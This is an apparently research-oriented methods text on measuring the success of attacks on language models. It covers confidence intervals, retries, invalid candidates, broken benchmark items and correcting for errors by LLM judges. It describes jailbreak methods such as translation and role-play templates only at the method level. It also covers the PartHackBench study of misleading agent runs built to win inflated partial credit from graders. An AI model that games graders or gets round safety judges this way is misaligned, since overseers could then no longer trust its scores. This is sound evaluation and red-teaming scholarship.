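Repeated attempts on the same goal can add little evidence about how the target would respond to other goals. Suppose a team makes 20 attempts on each of 50 goals, and the target always helps on five of the goals and never on the other 45. The log contains 100 successes in 1,000 attempts, and treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 12%. But the last 19 attempts on each goal only repeated the first result, so the evidence about other goals is 5 successes in 50, which gives an interval of about 4% to 21%.

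If instead every goal had the same 10% chance on each attempt, the 1,000 results would be close to independent and the narrow interval would be about right. Real goals usually lie somewhere in between. Miller considers a case where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With 20 answers to each of 50 questions, his formula gives about the same precision as one answer to each of 136 questions. Unlimited answers to each of the 50 questions would raise that equivalent only to 150.

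Miller's remedy is to average the attempts on each goal, then calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. When goals are related, he recommends a clustered standard error, which grows as results within a group become more alike. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two were almost the same. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, handles clusters by resampling whole groups of results. Attack goals can be related too. Nguyen and colleagues chose their subset of 50 requests to avoid near-duplicates, but three of them concern breaking into government databases.

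Errors like these seem common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Intervals based on them would need to be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

The 19 extra attempts are valuable if the team only wants to know about these 50 goals. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). In the example with five vulnerable goals, the team knows the success rate on its own 50 goals almost exactly but is still very unsure about the rate on similar goals. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy,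 so a report should state which one its interval describes. An interval for similar goals also assumes that the tested goals resemble a random sample of such goals, which is probably untrue of a list of requests that someone picked for being shocking.

Repeated attempts also show whether failures are concentrated on particular goals. Several models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks that NIST examined, one about reading tables and the other about judging logical arguments. Compared with the logic tasks, results on the table tasks varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that a developer can target repairs at an agent that always fails the same tasks, but can't do this if different tasks fail on each run. The NIST draft suggests considering item-level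 results alongside averages, and the Princeton researchers also ask for each task's variation across runs.

Even a complete set of attempts from one run may understate how much results vary between runs, because an attack search that started with a different rewrite could have followed a different path on every goal. Nguyen and colleagues therefore count their 100 answers per request as one experiment and recommend repeating the complete run to measure how much the result changes.

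### Comparing outcomes goal by goal

If two methods are tested on the same goals, the log allows a paired comparison. In the earlier example, the attack succeeds on 20 of 50 goals and the plain requests succeed on 15, a difference of 10 percentage points. If a reader has only the totals and treats them as separate samples, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −9 to +29 points.

With outcomes for each goal, the reader can subtract one method's result from the other's on the same goal. The attack gained eight goals (+1 each), lost three (−1 each) and made no difference on 39 (0 each). The average is still 10 points, but the standard error of these 50 differences gives an interval from about −3 to +23. The interval is narrower because some goals are easy for both methods and others are hard for both, and the subtraction removes that shared variation. *How to Run Statistics over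 LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends intervals on paired differences for the same reason.

The attack's advantage remains uncertain. If gains and losses were equally likely, 11 changed goals would split at least as unevenly as eight to three about 23% of the time. A reader couldn't have calculated this from the totals alone, which are also compatible with an attack that gained 20 goals and lost all 15 of the others. That split would give an interval from −13 to +33.

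### Success by number of attempts

The log also contains the data for a success-against-budget curve of the kind that He and colleagues report. The team needs only the number of the first successful attempt for each goal. Suppose an attack with a limit of five produces these results on 50 goals:

| Attempt | First successes | Total so far | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8% |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 18% |
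| 3 | 3 | 12 | 24% |
| 4 | 5 | 17 | 34% |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 40% |

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) calculates its success rates at one, three and five attempts this way, from the same recorded searches. This requires no new runs if the search would have made the same early choices under a smaller limit. For repeated plain requests, the order of the responses doesn't matter, so a team can average over all possible orders. If one of 100 responses to a goal succeeded, a random ten of them would include it 10% of the time.

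A team may also want to report effort as a single number. In this example, the attack needed an average of 2.9 attempts on the 20 goals where it succeeded, but that average leaves out the 30 goals where it used all five attempts and failed. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* counts each failed goal at the full limit, which gives an average of 4.16 attempts here. This average depends on the limit. If the team allowed ten attempts and the extra five produced no new successes, it would rise to 7.16, even though the attack succeeded on the same goals after the same number of attempts.

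Some searches end early for reasons unrelated to success, such as an outage. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, estimates its curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial before it ends. A goal without a success is "censored", meaning researchers know only that it hadn't succeeded by its last attempt. At each step, the calculation includes only the goals still being attempted.

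Suppose four of the 50 goals succeed on the first attempt, and an outage then ends the search on six of the other 46. Of the 40 that continue, five succeed on the second attempt. The estimated share of goals still unachieved after two attempts is 46/50 × 35/40, or 80.5%, so the success rate within two attempts is 19.5%. Counting the six interrupted goals as failures would give 18%, and dropping them would give 20.5%.

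The calculation assumes that the lost goals would have had similar results to the ones that remained. This is probably true if a random outage caused the losses, but not if a provider's filter cut off the most harmful requests. The team can only tell these cases apart if it recorded why each search ended.

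## Counting invalid, failed and excluded candidates

Some entries in an attempt log have no usable result because the candidate was garbled, the service went down, or the software couldn't read the judge's reply. Before calculating a success rate, evaluators have to decide whether each of these entries used up an attempt, counts as a failure, deserves a retry, or belongs in a separate count.

How to count a lost candidate depends mostly on what caused the loss. A candidate lost because of the method under test should count against the method, while one lost because of a fault outside the test should not count as an attempt.

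| What drops out | Does it use up budget? | How to count it | Effect of a wrong choice on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed or rule-breaking candidate | Yes | If a goal never gets a valid candidate, the attack failed on it | Dropping the goal raises the rate |
| Duplicate candidate | Yes | Score it like any other and report how many there were | Free replacements give the attack extra tries and raise the rate |
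| Duplicate goal | No | Merge before the run | Counting it twice moves the rate either way |
| Refusal by the attacking model | Yes | The attack failed, but the target was not tested; report the number | Dropping the goal usually raises the rate |
| Timeout | Only if the method was slow | Failure if the method exceeded a stated limit; retry if the service stalled | Free retries for a slow method raise the rate; blaming it for a stalled service lowers the rate |
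| Service error | No | Retry a fixed number of times, then report separately | Counting it as a failure lowers the rate |
| Unreadable judge output | No | Ask the judge again about the same saved response, then ask a person | Counting it as a failure lowers the rate; dropping it moves the rate either way |
| Broken test item | No | Repair it, or remove it for every method | Removing only the items that a model failed raises the rate |

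Counting a lost goal as a failure lowers an attack's success rate, which is cautious when a researcher claims that the attack works but flattering when a developer claims that the target model is safe. Suppose an attacking model refuses to write anything for 30 of 50 harmful goals, and its candidates succeed on five of the other 20. The attack's success rate is 5 of 50, or 10%, which is about what someone using it should expect. But the target was tested on only 20 goals, and the attack succeeded on 25% of those. Neither figure shows how the target would handle the 30 missing goals, which are probably the most harmful ones because models tend to refuse those. A safety report should give the total number of goals, the number tested on the target and the number that succeeded.

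Unreadable verdicts also need to be counted carefully. Suppose a judge marks 12 of 50 responses as successes and 32 as failures, and gives no readable verdict on the other six. The success rate is 24% if the six count as failures and 27% if the team drops them, but it could be as high as 36% if all six were successes. The 36% figure is a serious possibility when the judge is a language model that declines to discuss dangerous text, because such a judge will fail to give verdicts on real successes more often than on harmless replies. Asking the judge again takes little effort and leaves the response unchanged, whereas running the target again would replace the response and give the attack another try.

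### PartHackBench: from 54 candidates to ten successes

*PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) reports enough counts to follow candidates through every stage. It studies attacks on graders that give AI agents partial credit for unfinished tasks. Each task takes place in a small simulated environment and has three to five conditions to meet. One simple grader bases credit on the largest number of conditions that were true at any one moment. An agent that meets all three conditions of a task and then undoes one gets full marks, while an honest agent that stops after two gets two-thirds, even though both leave the task in the same state.

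A language model made three attempts at a misleading run of this kind for each of 18 held-out tasks, producing 54 candidates. To qualify, a candidate had to follow the environment's rules and finish with exactly the same conditions met as an honest run, and the same ones credited to the agent. The match matters because a run that achieved more would deserve a higher score. The attack succeeded if the grader scored the candidate more than 0.10 above the honest run on a 0-to-1 scale.

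Against the simple grader, 37 of the 54 candidates were valid, 15 of the 18 tasks ended up with a matching candidate, and the attack succeeded on ten. That gives three rates:

- invalid-candidate rate: 17 of 54, or 31%
- success among matched tasks (the conditional rate): 10 of 15, or 67%
- success over all tasks (the end-to-end rate): 10 of 18, or 56%

The 54 and 37 are numbers of candidates and the 15 and ten are numbers of tasks, so dividing ten by 37 would not give a meaningful rate. Invalid candidates used up attempts, as they should. The software allowed one retry if the connection failed or the output had the wrong format, so the 31% may understate how often the attacking model produced malformed output.

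The researchers ran separate attacks on other graders, including a DeepSeek language model that read a record of the run and assigned a score. Against the DeepSeek grader, 34 of the 54 candidates were valid, 14 tasks had a match and four attacks succeeded. The invalid-candidate rate was therefore 20 of 54 (37%), the conditional success rate 4 of 14 (29%) and the end-to-end rate 4 of 18 (22%). The table also includes a version of the simple grader that additionally checks who performed each action, and a Gemini model that scores against a checklist it wrote from the task instructions.

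| Grader under attack | Invalid candidates | Matched tasks | Successes | Conditional rate | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple grader | 17 of 54 (31%) | 15 | 10 | 67% | 56% |
| Simple grader that checks who acted | 15 of 54 (28%) | 16 | 10 | 62.5% | 56% |
| DeepSeek judge | 20 of 54 (37%) | 14 | 4 | 29% | 22% |
| Gemini judge with checklist | 18 of 54 (33%) | 15 | 3 | 20% | 17% |

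The conditional rate can make an attack look worse just because it is better at producing valid candidates. This happened with the two simple graders, each of which the attack beat on ten of 18 tasks. Against the grader that checks who acted, the attack found one more match but failed to fool the grader there, so its conditional rate was lower.

The conditional rate is still useful for judging the grader because it estimates how often a matched pair fools it. But it applies to the unmatched tasks only if they resemble the matched ones, and in this study they probably don't. Against the simple grader, the attack succeeded on ten tasks, where the honest run had met 25% to 60% of the conditions. The honest run had met 60% to 67% of the conditions on the five matched tasks where the attack failed, and 67% to 75% on the three unmatched tasks. Applying the conditional rate of 67% to those three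 would predict two more successes. However, the attack succeeded on only one of the six matched tasks where the honest run had met at least 60% of the conditions.

The average score inflation has the same limitation. Yang and colleagues report that the simple grader gave misleading runs 0.252 more credit on average, and they state that this figure covers only matched tasks. Counting the three unmatched tasks as zero would lower it to 0.21.

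### The comparison with a clinical trial

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients drop out of a trial. The standard approach, called intention-to-treat analysis, counts every enrolled patient in the group the trial assigned them to, even if they stopped taking the drug. Suppose 100 patients receive a new drug, 30 of them stop because of side effects, and 49 of the remaining 70 recover. The recovery rate among patients who kept taking it is 70%. If six of the 30 who stopped also recover, the rate for all 100 is 55%. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs the 55%, because she can't know in advance which patients will stop.

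The end-to-end rate has the same advantage, since someone choosing an attack can't know which goals its candidate generator will fail on. It also covers the same goals for every method. If researchers drop each method's hard cases, they end up comparing methods on different goals, just as a trial becomes unfair when the sickest patients leave only one group.

The comparison with drug trials is limited because a patient who stops taking the drug may recover anyway, so the recovery rate for all enrolled patients can be higher than the rate for those who kept taking it. An attack can't succeed on a goal for which it has no valid candidate, so the end-to-end success rate can never exceed the conditional one.

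### Service errors and retries

Software can easily record a service error as a result of the attack or the target, even though it has nothing to do with either. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved full success in 61 of 100 runs. Anthropic's service returned an "overloaded" error on 91 of the model's 1,135 calls, and the controlling software logged each one as a refusal. An error from the third step onwards ended the run. Of the 42 runs with at least one error, three still achieved full success. The other 58 runs had no errors, and the totals imply that all of them succeeded.

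The measured rate is therefore 61% if interrupted runs count as failures and 100% if the team excludes every run with an error. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 85 of its 100 runs, so how the team treats these errors determines which model looks more reliable. The 100% may be too high, because a run that was going badly would probably have needed more calls, giving it more chances to hit an error and be excluded.

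Claude's 61% rate is too low because it counts runs interrupted by errors as failures, as the paper says. Elsewhere, the paper argues that the errors don't bias the rate because they were independent of the model's behaviour. That argument would work for a rate that left out the interrupted runs, but the 61% includes them.

An earlier draft was worse, reporting the errors as a 42% refusal rate. The author corrected this using the saved responses. All 91 errors had the same message and arrived in about half a second, while genuine answers took two to five seconds. The software also deleted and repeated any run in which every call failed, so a complete outage did not appear in the results, while a partial one counted against the model.

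Retrying would have avoided most of this, but it can introduce its own bias. *Handling Errors*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, warns that some kinds of input may trigger a bug in the agent more often than others, so retrying gives the agent more chances to succeed on those inputs. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of attempts, fails normally on 40% and crashes on 30%, and that it crashes only on attempts that were already going badly. Retrying each crash once raises the success rate to 39%. Retrying until the agent finishes raises it to 43%, the same rate as excluding the crashes. The documentation recommends checking afterwards whether retried cases have different results from the rest.

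Default settings can also change the reported success rate. Inspect normally stops an evaluation at the first error. If a user allows errors in up to 10% of cases, it leaves the failed cases unscored by default. On a test with 50 goals, this could remove five from the denominator, so 20 successes would give 44% instead of 40%. The software displays a warning, but a reader who sees only the final percentage won't know about it.

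A run can time out because the agent worked too long or because a service it used was slow. Inspect lets users limit an agent's working time separately from total elapsed time, for example to ten minutes of work within a half-hour limit. This helps keep slow services from using up the agent's working time, although UK AISI notes that with some providers working time includes retries.

### When a crash is the agent's own fault

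A service fault isn't always easy to tell apart from a failed attempt. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for the same Claude model under six settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The settings ranged from strict enforcement of each task's recommended memory and processing power to no limit. With the limits removed, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by six percentage points.

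When Anthropic raised the limits to three times the recommended amount, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway, so a team that dropped them would have inflated the score. When the limits were raised further, success rose by almost four percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra memory let the agent use approaches that it couldn't use before.

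On one task, some models start by installing several large software packages and run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. The crash is a fair failure if the limit is part of the test, but if a brief spike in memory use ends an otherwise sound attempt, the test is at fault. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory and setting a separate, higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. A team can set both levels in a pilot, before it has scores that could bias the choice.

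Terminal-Bench used this method to set the limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. The remaining errors are mostly model refusals and answers that exceed the maximum length. The model's own behaviour causes these, so a team shouldn't retry or exclude them as if they were outages.

### Broken test items

Sometimes the test item is at fault. SWE-bench Pro gives a model real software projects to change and checks the result with hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. A researcher working with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks, and software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249, or 34.1%.

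Models can pass some broken tasks. Some hidden tests reject correct solutions for lacking details that weren't in the instructions, while others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. The top pass rate OpenAI reports is 80.3%, which means that the model with that score failed about 144 tasks. If about 219 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 75 of them. Removing every broken task would therefore remove passes as well as failures.

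A team that removes items after seeing the scores needs a removal rule that doesn't depend on them. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. Ten of its failures are correct solutions that overly strict tests rejected, and ten of its passes are incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted. A team that investigates only the failures removes ten tasks and reports 60 of 90, or 67%. A team that investigates only the passes also removes ten and reports 50 of 90, or 56%. Reviewing all 100 tasks the same way removes twenty and gives 50 of 80, or 62.5%.

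There is good reason to start with failures, where a faulty test is easiest to notice. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that a model did not consistently solve in an earlier benchmark. That sample can show that many failures are unfair, but not how many passes are undeserved. In the SWE-bench Pro review, the filter also looked at the models' attempts, and the 445 tasks it didn't flag received no deeper review. The 30% figure could therefore be too low, particularly for weak tests, which cause no suspicious failures. Even counting only flagged tasks, the engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

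A team can use model attempts to find suspicious items and still judge those items blind, provided it also reviews a random sample of the others. Reviewers see only the instructions, the tests and the reference solution, and decide whether to remove each item without knowing which models passed. OpenAI's engineers did part of this by forming a judgment from those materials before they looked at the filter's analysis or the record of an attempt. The report should give the scores with and without the removed items.

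Repairing an item is often better than removing it, because it preserves the benchmark's range of tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a corrected version. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). These defects therefore affected estimates of what agents can do more than comparisons between agents.

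### What the invalid-candidate rate can reveal

A high invalid-candidate rate can mean that the attacking model is poor at producing valid candidates, that the rules are stricter than intended, or that the checking software has a bug. Reading a sample of rejected candidates usually shows which. A high rate also means that the attack's effective budget was smaller than stated. In the PartHackBench run against the simple grader, three attempts per task yielded only about two valid candidates per task.

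If two methods have very different invalid rates, part of the gap in their success rates may come from formatting. This is unlikely to explain the difference between graders in PartHackBench. The attack on the DeepSeek judge had only three more invalid candidates and one fewer matched task than the attack on the simple grader, but six fewer successes.

A rate that changes during a run is more worrying. The provider may have updated the attacking model, the search may have moved towards candidates that break the rules, or someone may have loosened the validity check. Suppose a pipeline writes one candidate for each of 50 goals, and the check rejects any rewording that no longer asks for the harmful thing. For the first 25 goals, it rejects ten candidates, and three of the other 15 succeed. The team decides the check is too strict and switches it off. For the last 25 goals, 15 candidates would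 have passed the check, and three of them succeed. The other ten are innocent rewordings, and the target answers eight of them.

The pipeline now reports 14 successes in 50 goals (28%), where the original check would have given six (12%). Between the first and second halves of the run, the invalid rate fell from 40% to zero while successes rose from three to 11. The overall invalid rate of 20% looks unremarkable because it averages the two halves. A team should therefore report the invalid rate for each stage of the run, along with the version of the check used.

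If the log contains every candidate, the team can repair this mistake by applying the original check to the second half, which brings the result back to 12%. It can't apply the looser check to the first half, because the ten rejected candidates were never sent to the target, so there are no responses to score. If the original check was faulty, the team has to correct it and start the run again.

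## Checking the judge and correcting for its errors

Once a team decides which attempts to count, the success rate depends on the judge's verdicts. Two judges can disagree because one made a mistake or because they apply different definitions of success. Human labels help correct mistakes, but only after the team has chosen a definition.

| Judge | What it counts as success | Successes it can miss | Failures it can pass |
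|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | A response with no listed refusal phrase | Harmful answers that happen to contain a listed phrase | Translations, jokes, nonsense |
| Trained classifier | Text like the harmful examples in its training data | Kinds of harm its training left out | Refusals that mention weapons |
| Language-model judge | Whatever its instructions describe | Harm its instructions leave out | Confident answers that are useless |
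| Person | Whatever the guidelines describe | Harm outside the person's expertise | Technical answers that look right but don't work |

Keyword rules can undercount successful attacks, although they are better known for overcounting them. The list of 37 phrases that Wan and colleagues used includes "never" and "is not", so a complete set of harmful instructions counts as a failed attack if it contains either. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a keyword rule gave one attack a success rate of zero on every model, while a judge designed to catch unreliable answers gave it rates of up to 43%.

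A classifier used as a judge may have learned to detect something other than what the evaluation is meant to measure. Wan and colleagues tried a toxic-language classifier, which flagged three of 1,040 responses. It missed all 48 that a human reader had counted as successes, because harmful instructions are usually politely worded.

The translation attack in Nguyen and colleagues' study is an extreme case of judges applying different definitions of success. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases under a keyword rule but in only 4 under written criteria. The written criteria come from StrongREJECT, a published judging method that treats a response as a refusal if it gives no specific help with the request, so a translation of the request scores zero. But no judge in the study was always the strictest. The trained classifier counted most of the translation cases as successes but none of the 150 science-fiction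 template cases, while the written criteria counted 56 of those as successes.

In the same study's test of 100 responses to each plain request, the success rate was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the written criteria. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request, which a keyword rule provides no basis for rejecting.

### Eight judges on the same responses

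Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same 1,040 responses, which came from one attack on two Llama models. The first author, who couldn't see the judges' verdicts, labelled 48 responses as successes and 992 as failures. Four of the judges were the language model GPT-4o with different instructions.

| Judge | Responses passed | Successes missed (of 48) | Failures passed (of 992) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
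| Keyword rule | 68 | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 65 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 58 | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 48 | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 50 | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 65 | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

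Kappa measures agreement with the human labels beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. It is more informative here than plain agreement. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human on 92.3% of responses, but a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on 95.4%. Because the human and OpenAI Moderation each rarely recorded a success, they would agree on about 90.3% of responses by chance alone. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, or (92.3 − 90.3)/(100 − 90.3), which is about 0.21.

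A judge's total can also match the human's when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale passed 48 responses, the same number as the human, but 16 of them were failures, and it missed 16 real successes. Counting only the maximum score as a pass lowered kappa from 0.65 to 0.31.

Some of these disagreements are about definitions. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the GPT-4o judge with yes-or-no criteria treated it as parody, a disagreement that more labels wouldn't resolve.

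The choice of judge could reverse a conclusion about which model is safer. Human labelers counted 22 successes in 520 responses for Llama 2 and 26 in 520 for Llama 3, a small difference. The HarmBench classifier counted 23 and 10, which makes Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI Moderation counted 18 and 40, which makes Llama 3 look more dangerous, and this difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. The other six judges put the models within one percentage point of each other.

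The errors have identifiable causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of them were responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation, which evaluates the response without the request, flagged 34 of the failed attacks on Llama 3. The keyword rule classified 32 of those responses as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

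Larger differences were more robust. All eight judges ranked a second attack, which alters the model itself, far above the first, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The error counts all depend on one person's labels. There were only 48 successes, so a second annotator who disagreed about five of them could change a judge's miss rate by around ten points.

### How judge errors change the rate

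Three quantities determine what a judge will report on average. The true success rate, α, is the share of responses that meet the chosen definition. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it passes by mistake. The judge's passes consist of the successes it recognises and the failures it lets through, so

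expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In Wan and colleagues' data, Llama Guard 3 has a TPR of 45/48, or 94%, and an FPR of 20/992, or 2%. With a true success rate of 4.6%, the formula gives a pass rate of 6.25%, which matches the 65 of 1,040 responses that Llama Guard 3 passed. Despite the low FPR, 20 of those 65 passes were wrong, because there were about 20 times as many failures as successes.

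Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. In their example, both systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected rates are 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
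|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

The judge is more lenient with B's responses, so it correctly passes more of B's real successes but also wrongly passes more of B's failures. These effects cancel out in the accuracy figure, but both raise B's measured success rate. Collecting more responses would only make the false 14-point difference look more certain.

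In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier's true positive rate was 77% on Llama 2 and 38% on Llama 3. A judge's error rates can also differ between attacks, which can distort comparisons between them. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks which append meaningless strings to a request may produce more garbled, invented answers, and that common judges tend to count such answers as successes.

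### Working back to the true rate

A team that knows its judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50% for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50% for system B. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction relies on error rates that are themselves estimates, so it inherits their uncertainty. Suppose a judge passes 12 of 50 responses (24%), and a team estimates from a validation sample that the judge's TPR is 80% and its FPR is 10%. The corrected rate is (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70, or 20%. But if the 10% comes from five mistakes on 50 labelled failures, its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%. Across that range, the corrected rate falls from about 26% to about 5%, before the team allows for uncertainty in the TPR and the 24%.

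If real successes are rare, the correction can give impossible results. With the same judge, 3 passes out of 50 would give a corrected rate of −6%. The team should then report an upper limit on the true rate and say that it can't distinguish that rate from zero.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge barely distinguishes successes from failures. If the TPR is 55% and the FPR is 45%, the denominator is only 0.10, so one extra pass in 50 responses raises the reported rate by 2 points and the corrected rate by 20. Changing the formula won't fix this, so the team needs a better judge.

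Correcting a judge's results with error rates from the wrong mixture of responses can make them less accurate. Pooled over both models, the HarmBench classifier's TPR was 56% and its FPR 0.6%. Correcting each model's rate with these figures would give 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3, while the human labels give 4.2% and 5.0%. The correction would widen a false gap from 2.5 points to 4.5 because it applies the same error rates to both models, even though the classifier performed poorly on Llama 3's misinformation.

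### How a search multiplies false positives

These formulas apply to single responses. If a goal counts as a success when any of its responses passes, every attempt adds another chance of a judging error. With a false-positive rate f and K independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − (1 − f)^K, the best-of-K formula. An f of 1% and a K of 50 give the 39.5% in Nguyen and colleagues' illustration, and 512 attempts would give over 99%. To keep false successes below 5% of goals over 50 attempts, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. To show this with 95% confidence, a team would need to label about 3,000 failed responses and find that the judge had passed none of them.

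The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge always fails on the same 1% of goals and never on the others, 50 attempts produce false successes on only 1% of goals. But a guided search can produce more false successes than the calculation predicts.

When attackers get many attempts per request, the cutoff strongly affects the measured success rate. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write attacks, using StrongREJECT's scores (from 0 to 1) as feedback. With 512 attempts per request, their attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of the training requests against all eight targets at a cutoff of 0.5, and on 35% to 88% at a cutoff of 0.8. Some of the responses that passed only the lower cutoff may have been mildly harmful, but that cutoff makes the eight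 targets look equally weak.

For a small test, the easiest fix is often to read the responses that the judge passed. If the judge marks 20 of 50 goals as successes, a person can check the response behind each one. If a response actually failed, the person checks the next one that the judge passed for that goal. Verdicts corrected this way belong in the log of human interventions.

### Correcting for precision

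A team that labels only the responses its judge passed can't calculate the TPR or the FPR. It can still estimate the judge's precision, the share of passed responses that are real successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) proposes correcting success rates for judge error, and does so by multiplying the reported rates by the judge's precision. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. Only 1,437 of these were harmful, a precision of 22%. The paper gives 78% for the harmful responses and 22% for the 5,205 harmless ones, but the counts show that these percentages are reversed.

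Limbach and colleagues adapted the method for goals on which the judge passes several responses. If it passes K_z responses for goal z, and each has a probability p of being a real success, then the chance that at least one is real is 1 − (1 − p)^K_z. The corrected ASR is the average of this over all B goals:

corrected ASR = (1/B) × Σ [1 − (1 − p)^K_z].

Suppose the precision is 40% and the judge passes 0, 1, 2 and 5 responses on four goals. The chances of at least one real success on each goal are 0%, 40%, 64% and 92%, which average 49%. The judge's verdicts alone would give 75%. Multiplying that by the precision would give 30%, but this ignores the extra evidence from goals with several passes.

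The formula treats the passes on each goal as independent, but they often aren't. If a target answers one request with the same convincing parody every time, the judge's passes on that goal may all be wrong. Suppose the judge passes three responses on each of ten goals, and ten of those 30 passes are real successes. The formula estimates about seven successful goals. The true number could be as low as four, if the real successes are concentrated in a few goals, or as high as ten, if each goal has one.

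Labelling by hand every response the judge passed avoids the assumption. Limbach and colleagues could do this for one attack on a Llama 3 model with an added defence, because the judge had passed only 65 responses. The attack's success rate was 36.7% by the judge's labels and 11.7% by the human labels, or 22 and 7 of the 60 training requests.

The correction ignores real successes that the judge rejected, so the true rate could be higher than the corrected one. Uncertainty about p also lowers the result slightly on average, because the formula flattens out as p rises. The paper acknowledges both problems and warns that the result is still not a guaranteed lower bound, because of correlated mistakes and differences in precision between goals.

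Precision also doesn't carry over from one target to another, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 95% on a weak target where half of the responses are real successes, but only 27% on a strong target where 2% are.

### How to validate a judge

Validation starts with saved responses from the actual test and a written definition of success. The people who label the responses should see the request and the response, but not the judge's verdict, the attack or the target's name. Limbach and colleagues' labeller didn't know which attack or defence had produced each response. But the judge had counted every response in that sample as a success, and a labeller who knows this may be inclined to agree. Mixing in responses the judge rejected prevents that and lets the team estimate how many successes the judge missed.

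Suppose a judge passes 200 of 5,000 responses, and people label a random sample from each group:

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Labelled | Real successes in sample | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 200 | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| Fail | 4,800 | 200 | 4 | 96 |

The judge found 120 of an estimated 216 real successes, a TPR of 56%. The estimated FPR is 80 of 4,784, or 1.7%. A team that pooled its 300 labels would get a TPR of 60/64, or 94%, and an FPR of 40/236, or 17%. Both pooled rates are badly wrong because the sample contains half of the passes but only about 4% of the rejections.

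Schwinn and colleagues skipped the rejected responses because nearly all would have been obvious failures and labelling them would have used up the budget. Their concern is reasonable, since 200 labels in the example turned up only four missed successes, which leaves a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 240 for the number missed in the full set.
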